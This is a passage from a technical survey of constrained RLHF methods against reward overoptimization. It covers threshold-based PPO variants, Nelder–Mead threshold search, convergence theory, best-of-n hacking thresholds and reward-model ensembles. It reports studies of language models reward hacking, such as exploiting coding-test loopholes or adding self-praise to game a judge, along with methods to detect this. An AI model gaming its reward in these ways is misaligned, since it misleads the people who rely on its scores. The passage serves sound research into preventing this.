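| All-PPO | Maximize the weighted sum of components, with a limit on KL divergence | Ceilings |
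| ξ-PPO | Minimize KL divergence | Equalities |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO look for the model that meets the thresholds with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The starting model itself has zero KL divergence, so only the constraints force the model to change. Moskovitz and colleagues base this objective on an idea from Gao and colleagues, who compared KL divergence to a resource that training uses up.

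All-PPO most literally follows the rule "raise each component, but not past its proxy point". It maximizes the same weighted sum of components as ordinary PPO, so it also needs fixed weights. It couldn't use the KL objective instead, because a starting model below both proxy points would already satisfy every constraint, and training would leave it unchanged.

PPO-SAT needs fixed weights too, and its reward has a problem when a component can only be 0 or 1. As printed, the formula squares the distance between the threshold and each reply's own score, not the average score. With a threshold of 0.48, a reply that matches the reference's intent scores 1 and gets a squared penalty of about 0.27, while a mismatch scores 0 and gets about 0.23. This part of the reward is therefore highest when no reply matches, although the goal is for 48 percent of them to match. If the code follows the printed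 formula, PPO-SAT is a weak test of training toward targets without multipliers. The Lagrangian methods don't have this problem because they compare the threshold with an average.

### Results on the dialogue task

Moskovitz and colleagues trained each method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. ξ-PPO and μ-PPO got the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did worse than both. The scores appear only in a plot whose axis runs from about 0.58 to 0.70, so the methods differ by at most about a tenth of a point on the rescaled evaluation score.

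To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT ten tuning runs each, as many as they had used to estimate the thresholds. The chosen weights were 1.0 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR. Giving each method ten runs matches their compute well, but developers who use a weighted sum can usually choose tuning methods that need less compute, and ten runs cover only a coarse grid of weights.

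Moskovitz and colleagues also used the evaluation score to choose PPO's weights and to estimate the thresholds for the constrained methods, so all the methods benefited from the same score later used to compare them. The results therefore show that constrained training makes better use of a given quality measure, but not that its advantage would hold under a different measure, such as human ratings.

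The constraints worked as intended. μ-PPO approximately reached or exceeded both floors, All-PPO stayed below both ceilings, and ξ-PPO ended close to both targets. μ-PPO's intent score kept rising after passing its floor, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest this may explain why the method finished behind ξ-PPO. That explanation fits the argument that a floor can't push a component back down, although the gap between the two methods was small.

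They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each, using the settings chosen for the shorter runs. ξ-PPO held up better on average, which supports the claim that constrained training depends less on stopping at the right moment.

However, one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable after roughly twice the standard training time. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its evaluation score fell too. Three runs are too few to show how often this happens. A developer would still need to monitor the components and keep earlier copies of the model.

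### How much the thresholds matter

Moskovitz and colleagues repeated the ξ-PPO training with both thresholds 10 percent lower and with both 10 percent higher. Each change led to a worse final score.

With the lower thresholds, about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR, the evaluation score rose faster at first. The model met its targets early, and training could then reduce the KL divergence. But the score levelled off below the score reached with the original thresholds.

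Moskovitz and colleagues explain that with the higher thresholds, about 0.53 and 0.25, training ignored the KL reward and raised both components past the point where they were useful. In the mixed-advantage formula, if both components remain below their targets, both squashed multipliers approach 1. The weight on the KL reward then approaches 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, leaving nothing to hold the model near its starting point.

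The higher targets may also have been unreachable. In the plots of the single-reward runs, intent reached only about 0.50 and METEOR about 0.23. An unreachable equality constraint turns ξ-PPO into ordinary maximization of the components, without even a KL penalty. Setting a threshold too high could therefore be more dangerous than setting it too low.

A change of 10 percent is also large for this task, because it moves the intent threshold by 0.048, and the whole rise and fall in the intent-only runs spanned only about 0.06. The test shows that badly wrong thresholds reduce quality, but the best intent threshold could easily be 0.47 or 0.49.

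ξ-PPO got better evaluation scores with thresholds from the joint surface's predicted highest point than with thresholds from the two separate peaks. This is the best evidence that the surface was useful, but it doesn't show whether correlation between the components caused the difference, because any better pair of thresholds would produce the same result.

### Why the ceilings did worse

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute All-PPO's weaker performance to unstable training, which they trace to a "paradoxical" objective. All-PPO maximizes the components while its constraints penalize them for being too high. Without the squashing function, its Lagrangian is

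Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ − Σᵢ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ) = Σᵢ (αᵢ − μᵢ)vᵢ + Σᵢ μᵢθᵢ

where αᵢ is the fixed weight on component i. Whether training raises or lowers the component depends on whether μᵢ is below or above αᵢ.

The idea comes from an earlier paper by the same first author, *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023). *ReLOAD* illustrates it with an agent that has two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but a constraint limits the average reward to ½. The best policy takes each action half the time. If v is the average reward and μ is the Lagrange multiplier, the Lagrangian is v − μ(v − ½), which equals (1 − μ)v + μ/2.

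The agent does best by always taking the first action if the multiplier μ is below 1, and always taking the second if μ is above 1. Suppose the agent fully adapts to the current multiplier before each update, and each update changes μ by 0.8 × (v − ½). Starting from μ = 0.9, the agent always takes the first action, so v is 1 and μ rises to 1.3. The agent then always takes the second action, so v drops to 0 and μ falls back to 0.9. This cycle repeats forever. The average of v is ½, but neither policy in the cycle is close to the right one.

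Smaller steps don't necessarily help. *ReLOAD* also analyzes a simple saddle-point problem in which x is updated to minimize the product xy and y is updated to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both variables take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the squared distance from the solution is multiplied by 1 + η² at every step, so a smaller η slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

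Cycling also depends on where the threshold is set. If a ceiling is so low that the model always exceeds it, the multiplier only rises and the constraint comes to dominate training. If the ceiling is so high that the model never reaches it, the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint has no effect. Neither extreme causes cycling, but intermediate thresholds do, and proxy points are likely to be intermediate because quality peaks partway through a component's range.

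Averaging over runs can hide oscillation. In another *ReLOAD* experiment, a simulated robot had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked smooth when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Moskovitz and colleagues' plots of individual dialogue runs show stronger oscillations for All-PPO than for the other two Lagrangian methods. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also oscillated, though with long stable periods.

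Instability may be only part of the explanation. All-PPO stayed below both thresholds, and ξ-PPO also did worse when its targets were 10 percent too low. A ceiling allows any score below it, so All-PPO may not have reached the best combination of scores. All-PPO and ξ-PPO also used different task rewards, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ceilings from that of the objective.

### Whether fixed weights could do the same

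Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did well because they optimized the weights and the policy together. They note that even fixing the weights at the optimal multipliers would not guarantee the right policy. For the two-action agent, the optimal multiplier is 1, which makes (1 − μ)v zero, so every policy gets the same score and nothing leads the agent to take each action half of the time. In *ReLOAD*'s simulated control tasks, agents trained with fixed multipliers also did worse than agents trained with the paper's method.

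But this argument is weaker when KL divergence is part of the objective. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best policy for fixed multipliers:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(S(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, S is the weighted sum of rewards, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each set of weights has exactly one best policy. If a developer knew the optimal multipliers for μ-PPO or ξ-PPO, training to completion with those weights fixed would in theory give the same model as that method.

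The constrained methods probably help in practice by finding suitable weights during training. A developer can choose a threshold by measuring quality, but the right weight depends on the other components, the KL penalty and how long training lasts.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Standard theory shows that if the policy and the multipliers both follow suitable gradient methods, their averages over training approach a saddle point. A developer needs that guarantee for the final policy, which the theory doesn't provide. For example, the two-action agent's policy was exactly right on average but cycled between two wrong answers.

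Even the guarantee for averages can be slow to take effect. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a result by Ding and colleagues (2020) in which the constraint violation after K updates shrinks in proportion to 1/K^¼, so halving it would take 16 times as many updates.

A developer could in principle deploy the average as a mixture, saving every intermediate model and choosing one at random for each use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraints hold only on average over the random choice. Any one of the saved models could violate them badly. Averaging the models' parameters doesn't solve the problem either, because the resulting network doesn't generally behave like the average of the original networks.

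Theorists therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy and multipliers approach the solution. One technique is an optimistic update, which replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. Suppose a component was 0.04 below its threshold at the previous update and is now 0.02 below. An ordinary update would raise the multiplier in proportion to 0.02. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.02 − 0.04 = 0, so the multiplier stops rising before the component reaches the threshold. This reduces the overshooting that drives the cycle.

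Li, Ju and Shroff prove last-iterate convergence for a version of constrained RLHF with floors and a KL penalty. Their main theorem has three assumptions:

- Some policy exceeds every floor by a positive margin.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The starting model gives every possible answer a probability of at least some positive number p_min.

With suitable step sizes, each update then multiplies the distance to the solution by at most a constant ρ < 1. This distance is the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one, plus the squared error in the multipliers.

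This theorem applies to an idealized algorithm that can choose any probability distribution over answers and solve each update exactly. For a model with parameters, such as a neural network, Li, Ju and Shroff prove only that training approaches a neighborhood of the solution. They also assume that some model in the parameterized family exceeds every floor by a margin, that small parameter changes cause only small changes in log-probabilities, and that the error in each update is bounded.

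The neighborhood could be large. Its size is 2/(1 − ρ) times an error term, so if ρ were 0.99, the final distance could be up to 200 times that term. The error term also depends on p_min, which is tiny for language models. The least likely answer can't have a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible answers, and for 15-token replies from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that limit is below 10⁻⁷⁰.

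The theorem also does not cover ξ-PPO, the best method in the dialogue experiment. It requires a policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin to spare, which is impossible for ξ-PPO because an equality constraint is a floor and a ceiling at the same value. The theorem does cover floors like those in μ-PPO, and it covers ceilings because a ceiling on a component is a floor on its negative.

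Li, Ju and Shroff tested their approach on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one reward for helpfulness and a constraint on safety. They used large step sizes to make the ordinary Lagrangian method unstable. The optimistic version got higher scores on both helpfulness and safety. However, the same reward and safety models supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the experiment measures stability but not overoptimization.

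Their implementation also departs from the theory by applying the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and training the model with ordinary PPO-style updates. *ReLOAD* proves that making only one side optimistic is not enough in general. Its counterexample, the product xy, has no KL penalty to stabilize it, so the shortcut may still work in RLHF, but the support for it comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

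Lu and colleagues removed another unrealistic assumption from much of the earlier theory, that training has some chance of starting in every possible state. For a language model, this would require some chance of starting from every possible piece of partial text, but in practice training starts from a set of prompts. Their simplest fast method needs a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. An earlier method without the assumption had a rate of 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error took about 1,000 times as many. The new proofs cover policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, or that compute probabilities from a linear combination of fixed features, but not neural networks.

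## Searching for the thresholds during a single training run

Moskovitz and colleagues used far more computing to find their thresholds than to train with them. They fitted the quality surface to ten runs of 128,000 steps each, then trained the final model in one more run, for about 1.4 million steps in total. Ordinary PPO required as much computing, since it also had ten tuning runs.

The computation required also grows with the number of components. Each component needs its own training runs, five in this experiment. Fitting the surface also takes more data, because a degree-10 polynomial has 66 coefficients with two components, 286 with three and 1,001 with four. A developer has to repeat the whole process for a new model or task.

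Their alternative, NM-PPO, uses less compute because it searches for the thresholds while training a single model. It trains toward one pair of thresholds with ξ-PPO, which holds each component at its target, and then measures true quality. The result determines which pair to try next, and training continues from the current model.

### How the search moves

NM stands for Nelder–Mead, a search method from 1965 that looks for the highest or lowest point of a function by comparing its values at a few points. It needs no derivatives, which suits this problem because nobody has a formula for how quality depends on the thresholds.

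The search keeps a simplex, which is a set of N + 1 points when there are N thresholds. For two thresholds it is a triangle. Each step tries to replace the worst point, w. If b is the best point and c is the centroid (the average of all the points except w), the possible moves are:

- **Reflection** tests r = c + (c − w), the mirror image of the worst point on the far side of the centroid.
- **Expansion** tests c + 2(r − c), which is twice as far from the centroid in the same direction. The search tries it when r beats every point in the simplex.
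- **Contraction** tests c + ½(w − c), halfway between the centroid and the worst point. The search tries it when r is no better than the second-worst point.
- **Shrinking** moves every other point halfway toward b. The search does this when contraction fails to improve on w.

Suppose the (intent, METEOR) thresholds (0.44, 0.18), (0.46, 0.18) and (0.45, 0.20) have evaluation scores of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63. The first pair is the worst, so the search reflects it through the centroid of the other two, (0.455, 0.19), to get (0.47, 0.20). The next step depends on the reflected point's score.

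| Score at (0.47, 0.20) | Next move |
|---|---|
| Above 0.63 | Test (0.485, 0.21). Keep it if it also beats 0.63, otherwise keep (0.47, 0.20) |
| Above 0.61 but not above 0.63 | Keep (0.47, 0.20) |
| 0.61 or lower | Test (0.4475, 0.185). Keep it if it beats 0.58, otherwise shrink |

Shrinking would move (0.44, 0.18) to (0.445, 0.19) and (0.46, 0.18) to (0.455, 0.19).

The pseudocode printed by Moskovitz and colleagues keeps the inequalities of the original method, which minimizes a score, although the aim here is to maximize the evaluation score. Followed literally, it would rank (0.45, 0.20) as the worst pair and test (0.45, 0.16) in its place. The published searches move toward high scores, so their code presumably reverses the inequalities or the sign of the score. Anyone working from the printed version has to do the same.

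### Rules for searching while training

Testing a point takes a long time because the model must first train until it reaches the new thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues found three practical rules important.

The first is to set the starting thresholds near the initial model's own scores, with small random changes. When these were drawn from the whole range instead, the search proposed pairs that the model could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

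The second rule limits each attempt to one eighth of the training steps, or 32,000 steps in a run of 256,000. If the model hasn't reached the thresholds by then, the algorithm evaluates it anyway. The result recorded for a pair of thresholds may therefore come from a model that never reached them. If every attempt ran to the limit, the run would test only eight pairs, including the three in the starting triangle.

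Under the third rule, the algorithm reuses an earlier score if both new thresholds are within 5 percent of a pair the model has already reached. In the worked example, the intent threshold of the reflected point is 4.4 percent above that of (0.45, 0.20), and the METEOR thresholds are equal, so the algorithm would return that pair's score of 0.63 without training and keep the new point. It would even treat the example's first two starting pairs as the same. The rule saves computation but is coarse for this task, because 5 percent of the intent score is more than a third of the range over which quality rose and fell.

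### Results with two and three components

NM-PPO used 256,000 steps, twice as many as a standard run but less than a fifth of the 1.4 million that PPO and ξ-PPO needed, including their preliminary runs. It took about 20 hours on one GPU, also roughly twice the standard. Moskovitz and colleagues report strong evaluation scores for it.

They also plotted the triangle's path over the fitted surface. In one run the triangle settled at a local maximum, which shows that a single run can miss the global maximum. In another run it reached the global maximum. This gives the surface some independent support, since the search found the same region without using the surface.

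In a further test, they added BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, as a third component. They gave PPO 15 tuning runs instead of ten, then trained both methods with three random seeds. NM-PPO got better evaluation scores with a third of the total training steps. If PPO's runs again had 128,000 steps each, PPO used about 2 million steps in total and NM-PPO used about 680,000, which is more than two and a half times what NM-PPO used for two components.

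BLEU is a poor choice for testing whether the search can find where a component stops being useful, because it is also one of the six metrics in the evaluation score. Moskovitz and colleagues don't mention removing it from the score, so the models were probably trained directly on part of the measure used to evaluate them. Both methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them may still be fair.

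### What the search can miss

The region of reachable thresholds is small in the dialogue task, so Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the starting triangle has a moderate chance of already containing a reasonable pair. They don't report a comparison with trying the same number of random pairs near the starting scores and keeping the best one, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from Nelder–Mead's moves.

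The search can also miss a good model because it measures quality only when the model reaches its thresholds or the time limit. In one run, extra measurements made for a plot showed that the evaluation score peaked on the way to the next pair of thresholds, but the algorithm had no record of the peak. Measuring more often would fix this but require more evaluation.

Another difficulty is that the model keeps changing. The same pair of thresholds may score differently late in the run than early on, because the model may have drifted further from its starting point in other ways. Nelder–Mead reuses old scores on the assumption that the score at each point stays fixed.

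The algorithm returns the best pair in the simplex, which may not be the last one tested, so a developer should save the model at every tested pair. Evaluating the chosen model again would also be wise, since the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck.

NM-PPO still needs measurements of true quality, but fewer of them. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues collected 300 human ratings per model on this task for *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). At that rate, eight tests would take 2,400 ratings, compared with 60,000 for the full surface. But the search depends on ranking nearby pairs correctly, and human ratings may be too noisy for that.

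Nobody knows how the search scales to many components. With ten components, the starting simplex alone has 11 points, more than the eight attempts that the time limit guarantees. Moskovitz and colleagues call for tests with more components and larger feasible regions, and suggest Bayesian optimization as an alternative to Nelder–Mead.

### Early stopping

A simpler approach is to collect new human ratings throughout training and stop when they fall. This doesn't require thresholds or a record of the separate components.

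Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose an automatic version for shared GPU clusters. It stops a job after its held-out evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best saved model. In their simulations, it caught 99 percent of the overoptimizing jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught only 38 percent and stopped 25 percent of the healthy jobs, because the loss levels off in both kinds of job.

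These figures depend on how Zhang and colleagues built the simulator. They gave every overoptimizing job a single peak in quality followed by a decline, which is the pattern their rule detects. They also made the loss plateau at a similar point in every job, so the loss rule was bound to perform poorly. Real jobs might be harder to classify.

A more basic limitation of early stopping for composite rewards is that it can only choose among the models a run produces. In the earlier example with detail (a) and evidence (b), maximizing a + b puts the whole budget into detail. Perfect early stopping would halt at a = 1 and b = 0, where quality is 1, but a better mixture reaches a quality of 1.94. NM-PPO can in principle find such a mixture because it changes the targets for each component. A comparison with a PPO run that keeps its best saved model would show how much this matters in practice,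 but Moskovitz and colleagues don't make one.

### The threshold for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, allows a more exact calculation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the setting (n, in best-of-n) beyond which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

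They first convert each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that percentile, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

Q(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

because the highest of n random percentiles has density n uⁿ⁻¹. They prove that, as n grows, Q either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Any turning point satisfies

∫₀¹ q(u)(1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

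Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this integral from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, solves for n, and rounds it to a whole number.

In their toy example, q(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. Q(n) is then proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)], which peaks at n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5. If the best possible answer scores 1, expected quality is 0.19 for a single answer, 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 for n = 80.

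Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained proxies, using a reward model fitted to human preferences as the measure of true quality. With some proxies, quality followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as n increased. Others lowered quality from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which ignores the proxy. In a few cases, quality fell or stayed flat before rising. The single turning point can therefore be a minimum, and a developer should check that the solution isn't the worst value of n.

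HedgeTune needs true scores only for a one-time calibration, because best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and one sample of its answers is enough to predict quality at every n. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting model would almost never write, and the sample would be little help in predicting their quality. HedgeTune also adjusts only one setting, so with a composite score it could find the best n for a given set of weights, but not a separate limit for each component.

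### Doing without quality measurements

Component scores alone aren't enough to determine where a component stops being useful. Two developers could train the same model on the same rewards and get identical logs, but if one prefers shorter answers, their thresholds for detail should differ. Any method that doesn't measure quality during the run therefore needs another source of information. Several methods from 2026 try to use one, although none of those described below estimates a turning point for each component.

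The simplest option is a fixed rule. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets a floor for a helpfulness score at 70 percent of the way from the starting model's average to the average of a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer. This requires only reward model scores. For the approximate ranges in the dialogue plots (0.44 to 0.50 for intent and 0.18 to 0.23 for METEOR), the rule would give thresholds of about 0.48 and 0.215. The intent value matches the threshold from the fitted surface, but this is probably luck, since the rule doesn't use any information about quality.

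Girgis and colleagues instead set floors according to what each model could achieve. For correctness in mathematical reasoning, they required 75 percent from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90 percent from one with 3 billion and 95 percent from one with 7 billion. This avoids floors that a model can't reach, but a reachable floor can still be past the point where the component stops being useful.

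Other methods look for signs of overoptimization inside the networks. The Fudan survey by Wang and colleagues describes one that tracks the size of the activations in the language model's final layer, which drops sharply when the model starts using a high-scoring template regardless of the prompt. Another tests whether the reward model is more sensitive to changes in formatting than in meaning. A developer can use these signals to decide when to stop training, but they don't provide target values for the components. The survey also cautions that a signal used to control training comes under optimization pressure itself and may stop working.

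Another option is to learn from runs of smaller models. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when at least half of a model's answers to coding problems will exploit a loophole in the tests. Its simulator gives each problem a probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure. It uses reference runs to estimate how a reward for one answer changes these probabilities across all the problems. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset of this hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3 percent. Estimates from five actual runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5 percent because onset varies so much between runs.

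SimHack makes its prediction before the main run begins, but it still requires using held-out tests to label answers from the reference runs and from the larger model before training. It also predicts when half of the answers will be hacks, which differs from a proxy point because quality may have been falling for a while by then.

An AI agent can also search the training logs for the onset of reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a judge's score plus a bonus for a superficial feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Their agent saw the prompts, answers, grading criteria and total scores, but not how each total was split between the judge's score and the bonus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrowed down when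 the model began using it.

Across six runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference onsets by 120 steps in total, of which 82 came from one run where the shortcut spread slowly. For self-praise, it estimated step 482 when the reference was 478. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Because it compares early answers with later ones, it is better suited to choosing which saved model to go back to than to stopping a run in time. Each run had only one planted bias, and the paper leaves combinations of biases to future work.

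## Learned and hand-built rewards judged by a stronger reward model

The dialogue experiments measured quality with a formula based on word overlap and diversity. Later studies used a gold reward model to test constrained PPO and several alternatives. This is a more demanding test because the gold model has learned from preferences over whole answers.

### Constrained PPO with one learned reward

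In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reimplemented constrained PPO as a baseline for their own method. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 57,000 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. The language model being trained was Alpaca-7B.

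To find a threshold, they trained with ordinary PPO and took the proxy score at which the gold score peaked, as Moskovitz and colleagues had done to find the separate proxy points. They repeated this several times and kept the most conservative value. Their main text describes this threshold as a ceiling, but the appendix specifies ξ-PPO, which holds a reward at its threshold. They clipped the multiplier to between −1 and 1 instead of using tanh, which made it respond too slowly for runs with so few updates.

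The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins. A threshold fixes only the average score, which could stay the same while training replaces good answers with odd ones that the proxy overrates.

Constrained PPO got a lower gold score than the new method, which scored highest with all three proxies. The paper shows gold scores only as curves and gives no numerical threshold. Its text doesn't rank constrained PPO against the other baselines (PPO with and without a KL penalty, and two kinds of reward-model ensemble), but it describes constrained PPO as the least stable method, with answer lengths that varied unpredictably.

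This counts against constrained PPO, but the baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Keeping the most conservative of several noisy estimates tends to set the threshold too low. If the true peak is at 2.0 and the estimates from three runs are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the threshold will be 1.8. In the dialogue experiment, thresholds that were 10 percent too low reduced the final score.

A test with a single reward also doesn't measure interactions between components, because it has no weights to balance, no correlated scores and no joint proxy point. Dai and colleagues leave training with several reward models to future work.

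### Penalizing unfamiliar text

Dai and colleagues' own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), is based on the idea that reward models make their worst errors on text unlike their training data. It checks for such text one token at a time. Let β(a|s) be the probability that token a follows text s in the reward model's training data. BSPO treats the token as supported if β is above a cutoff, set to 0.0001 in the main experiments.

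To estimate β, the researchers kept the part of the reward network that predicts the next token, which developers normally remove. They trained it together with the score, which barely affected the score's accuracy.

BSPO then changes the value estimates that PPO uses to calculate advantages. After a supported token, the estimate follows the usual rule. After an unsupported token, the estimate's target is −15, which is lower than any value the reward model could produce. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", β is 0.6 for "Paris" and 0.00001 for "definitely". Training will discourage "definitely", even if the reward model would give the finished answer a high score. This suggests that the method can also penalize harmless but rare wording.

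Unlike a KL penalty, BSPO lets the model move far from its starting point, as long as its text stays similar to the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version improves at every step until it reaches the policy with the highest reward model score among those that use only supported tokens. The proof doesn't rule out errors in the reward model's scores on text similar to its training data.

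Those errors can be common. The researchers paired answers from ordinary PPO training with the initial model's answers to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same answer higher. Across three runs, the two models agreed on 58 to 62 percent of pairs with unsupported answers, where guessing would give 50 percent. The share of unsupported answers grew during training, which fits the explanation that unfamiliar text drives overoptimization. But the models agreed on only 72 to 76 percent of pairs with supported answers, so the proxy was wrong on about a quarter of those too.

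In a further test, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model directly on UltraFeedback, used GPT-4o to compare saved models, and converted the results to Elo ratings.

| Training method | Start | 79 steps | 158 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1178 | 1182 | 1164 |
| PPO on the lowest score in an ensemble | 1178 | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 1178 | 1225 | 1254 |

BSPO's final model won 61.5 percent of comparisons with the starting model. This test did not include constrained PPO.

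BSPO suits learned components because each has training data that defines where it is reliable. A word count has no training data and is accurate for any answer, however unusual. If a developer rewards length, answers eventually get worse as they get longer, and BSPO's rule against unfamiliar tokens doesn't directly address that.

### Rewards built from simple features

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) asked whether a few simple formulas could replace a learned reward model. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-family models using PPO with a KL penalty for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they scored the model's answers to 805 prompts with StarlingRM-34B, a leading open reward model at the time. They counted a reward as successful if this gold score kept rising along with it.

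They used four features:

- **Length** is the number of words divided by 100.
- **Repetition** is the share of three-word sequences that are unique, so a higher score means less repetition.
- **Relevance** is the similarity between the question and the answer, calculated from numerical representations of the two texts.
- **Question type** is open-ended or closed-ended, as classified by GPT-4. "How can I make a good first impression?" is open-ended, and "What does a urologist do?" is closed-ended.

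For open-ended questions, the full reward is length × repetition × relevance. For closed-ended questions, it drops length and replaces relevance to the question with similarity to a reference answer.

When length was the only reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, although answers kept getting longer. Relevance alone failed in a similar way. An earlier study had reported success with a length reward, and Kim and Seo suggest that this was because it trained for at most 400 steps, which would be too few to reach the decline.

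The table gives the rank correlation between the training reward and the gold score. A correlation of 1 means they always rise together. The table covers two sets of training prompts, one from Anthropic and one called AlpacaFarm, but the last two columns are for AlpacaFarm only. Win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. The task score measures word overlap with reference answers on 119 other language tasks.

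| Training reward | Correlation, Anthropic | Correlation, AlpacaFarm | Win rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Full reward with question types | 0.99 | 0.97 | 37.2 | 34.9 |

The full reward followed the gold score most closely and was the only one that didn't lower the task score. When Kim and Seo assigned question types at random, the win rate fell to 34.8 and the task score to 28.4. This dependence on question type is a problem for thresholds on an average over all prompts, as in constrained PPO, because a model could meet an average length target with long answers to factual questions and short answers to requests for advice.

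Kim and Seo multiplied the features so that each would restrain the others. Suppose one answer has 300 words and a repetition score of 0.5, while another has 200 words and a repetition score of 1, where a higher score means less repetition. With length counted in hundreds of words, adding the two features gives 3.5 and 3, so the more repetitive answer wins. Multiplying them gives 1.5 and 2, so it loses. In training, the multiplied version of the full reward produced shorter answers than the added version (165 tokens against 199), with less repetition and a slightly higher win rate. But multiplication does not cap any feature, so the repetitive answer would win again if it grew to 500 words, with a score of 2.5.

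The correlations are limited evidence because each comes from only about ten measurements along a training run, and Kim and Seo chose the features to match this gold model. They also added the features in a fixed order, so most other combinations are untested. When they extended training to 10,000 steps with two stronger models, the gold score levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger, and then fluctuated. The full reward delayed overoptimization, but the runs don't rule out a turning point.

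The full reward was also poor at distinguishing better answers from worse ones. On a standard benchmark, it picked the better answer 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for UltraRM-13B, a learned reward model. Yet training on the full reward gave a higher win rate than training on UltraRM-13B with the AlpacaFarm prompts (37.2 against 34.1), though a lower one with the Anthropic prompts (23.4 against 28.0). This is further evidence that accuracy on a fixed test set only weakly predicts how a reward will perform in training.

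### Combining several models of the same goal

An ensemble and a composite reward both combine several scores, but developers train all the reward models in an ensemble for the same goal. When two models of helpfulness disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement is a sign of error. A high helpfulness score and a low brevity score for the same answer, however, may both be right.

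Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the reward models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting λ times the variance from the average. Suppose five models all give answer A a score of 2, while four of them give answer B a 1 and the fifth gives it a 9. B has the higher average, 2.6 against 2, but A has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. The variance of B's scores is 10.24, so with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is about −2.5, below A's 2. Here the two conservative rules prevent one model's mistakenly high score from deciding the outcome.

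Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the models share a scale. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a model whose scores all happen to be three points low would nearly always supply the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in every pair close to zero. A developer who took the lowest of several component scores would face a similar problem.

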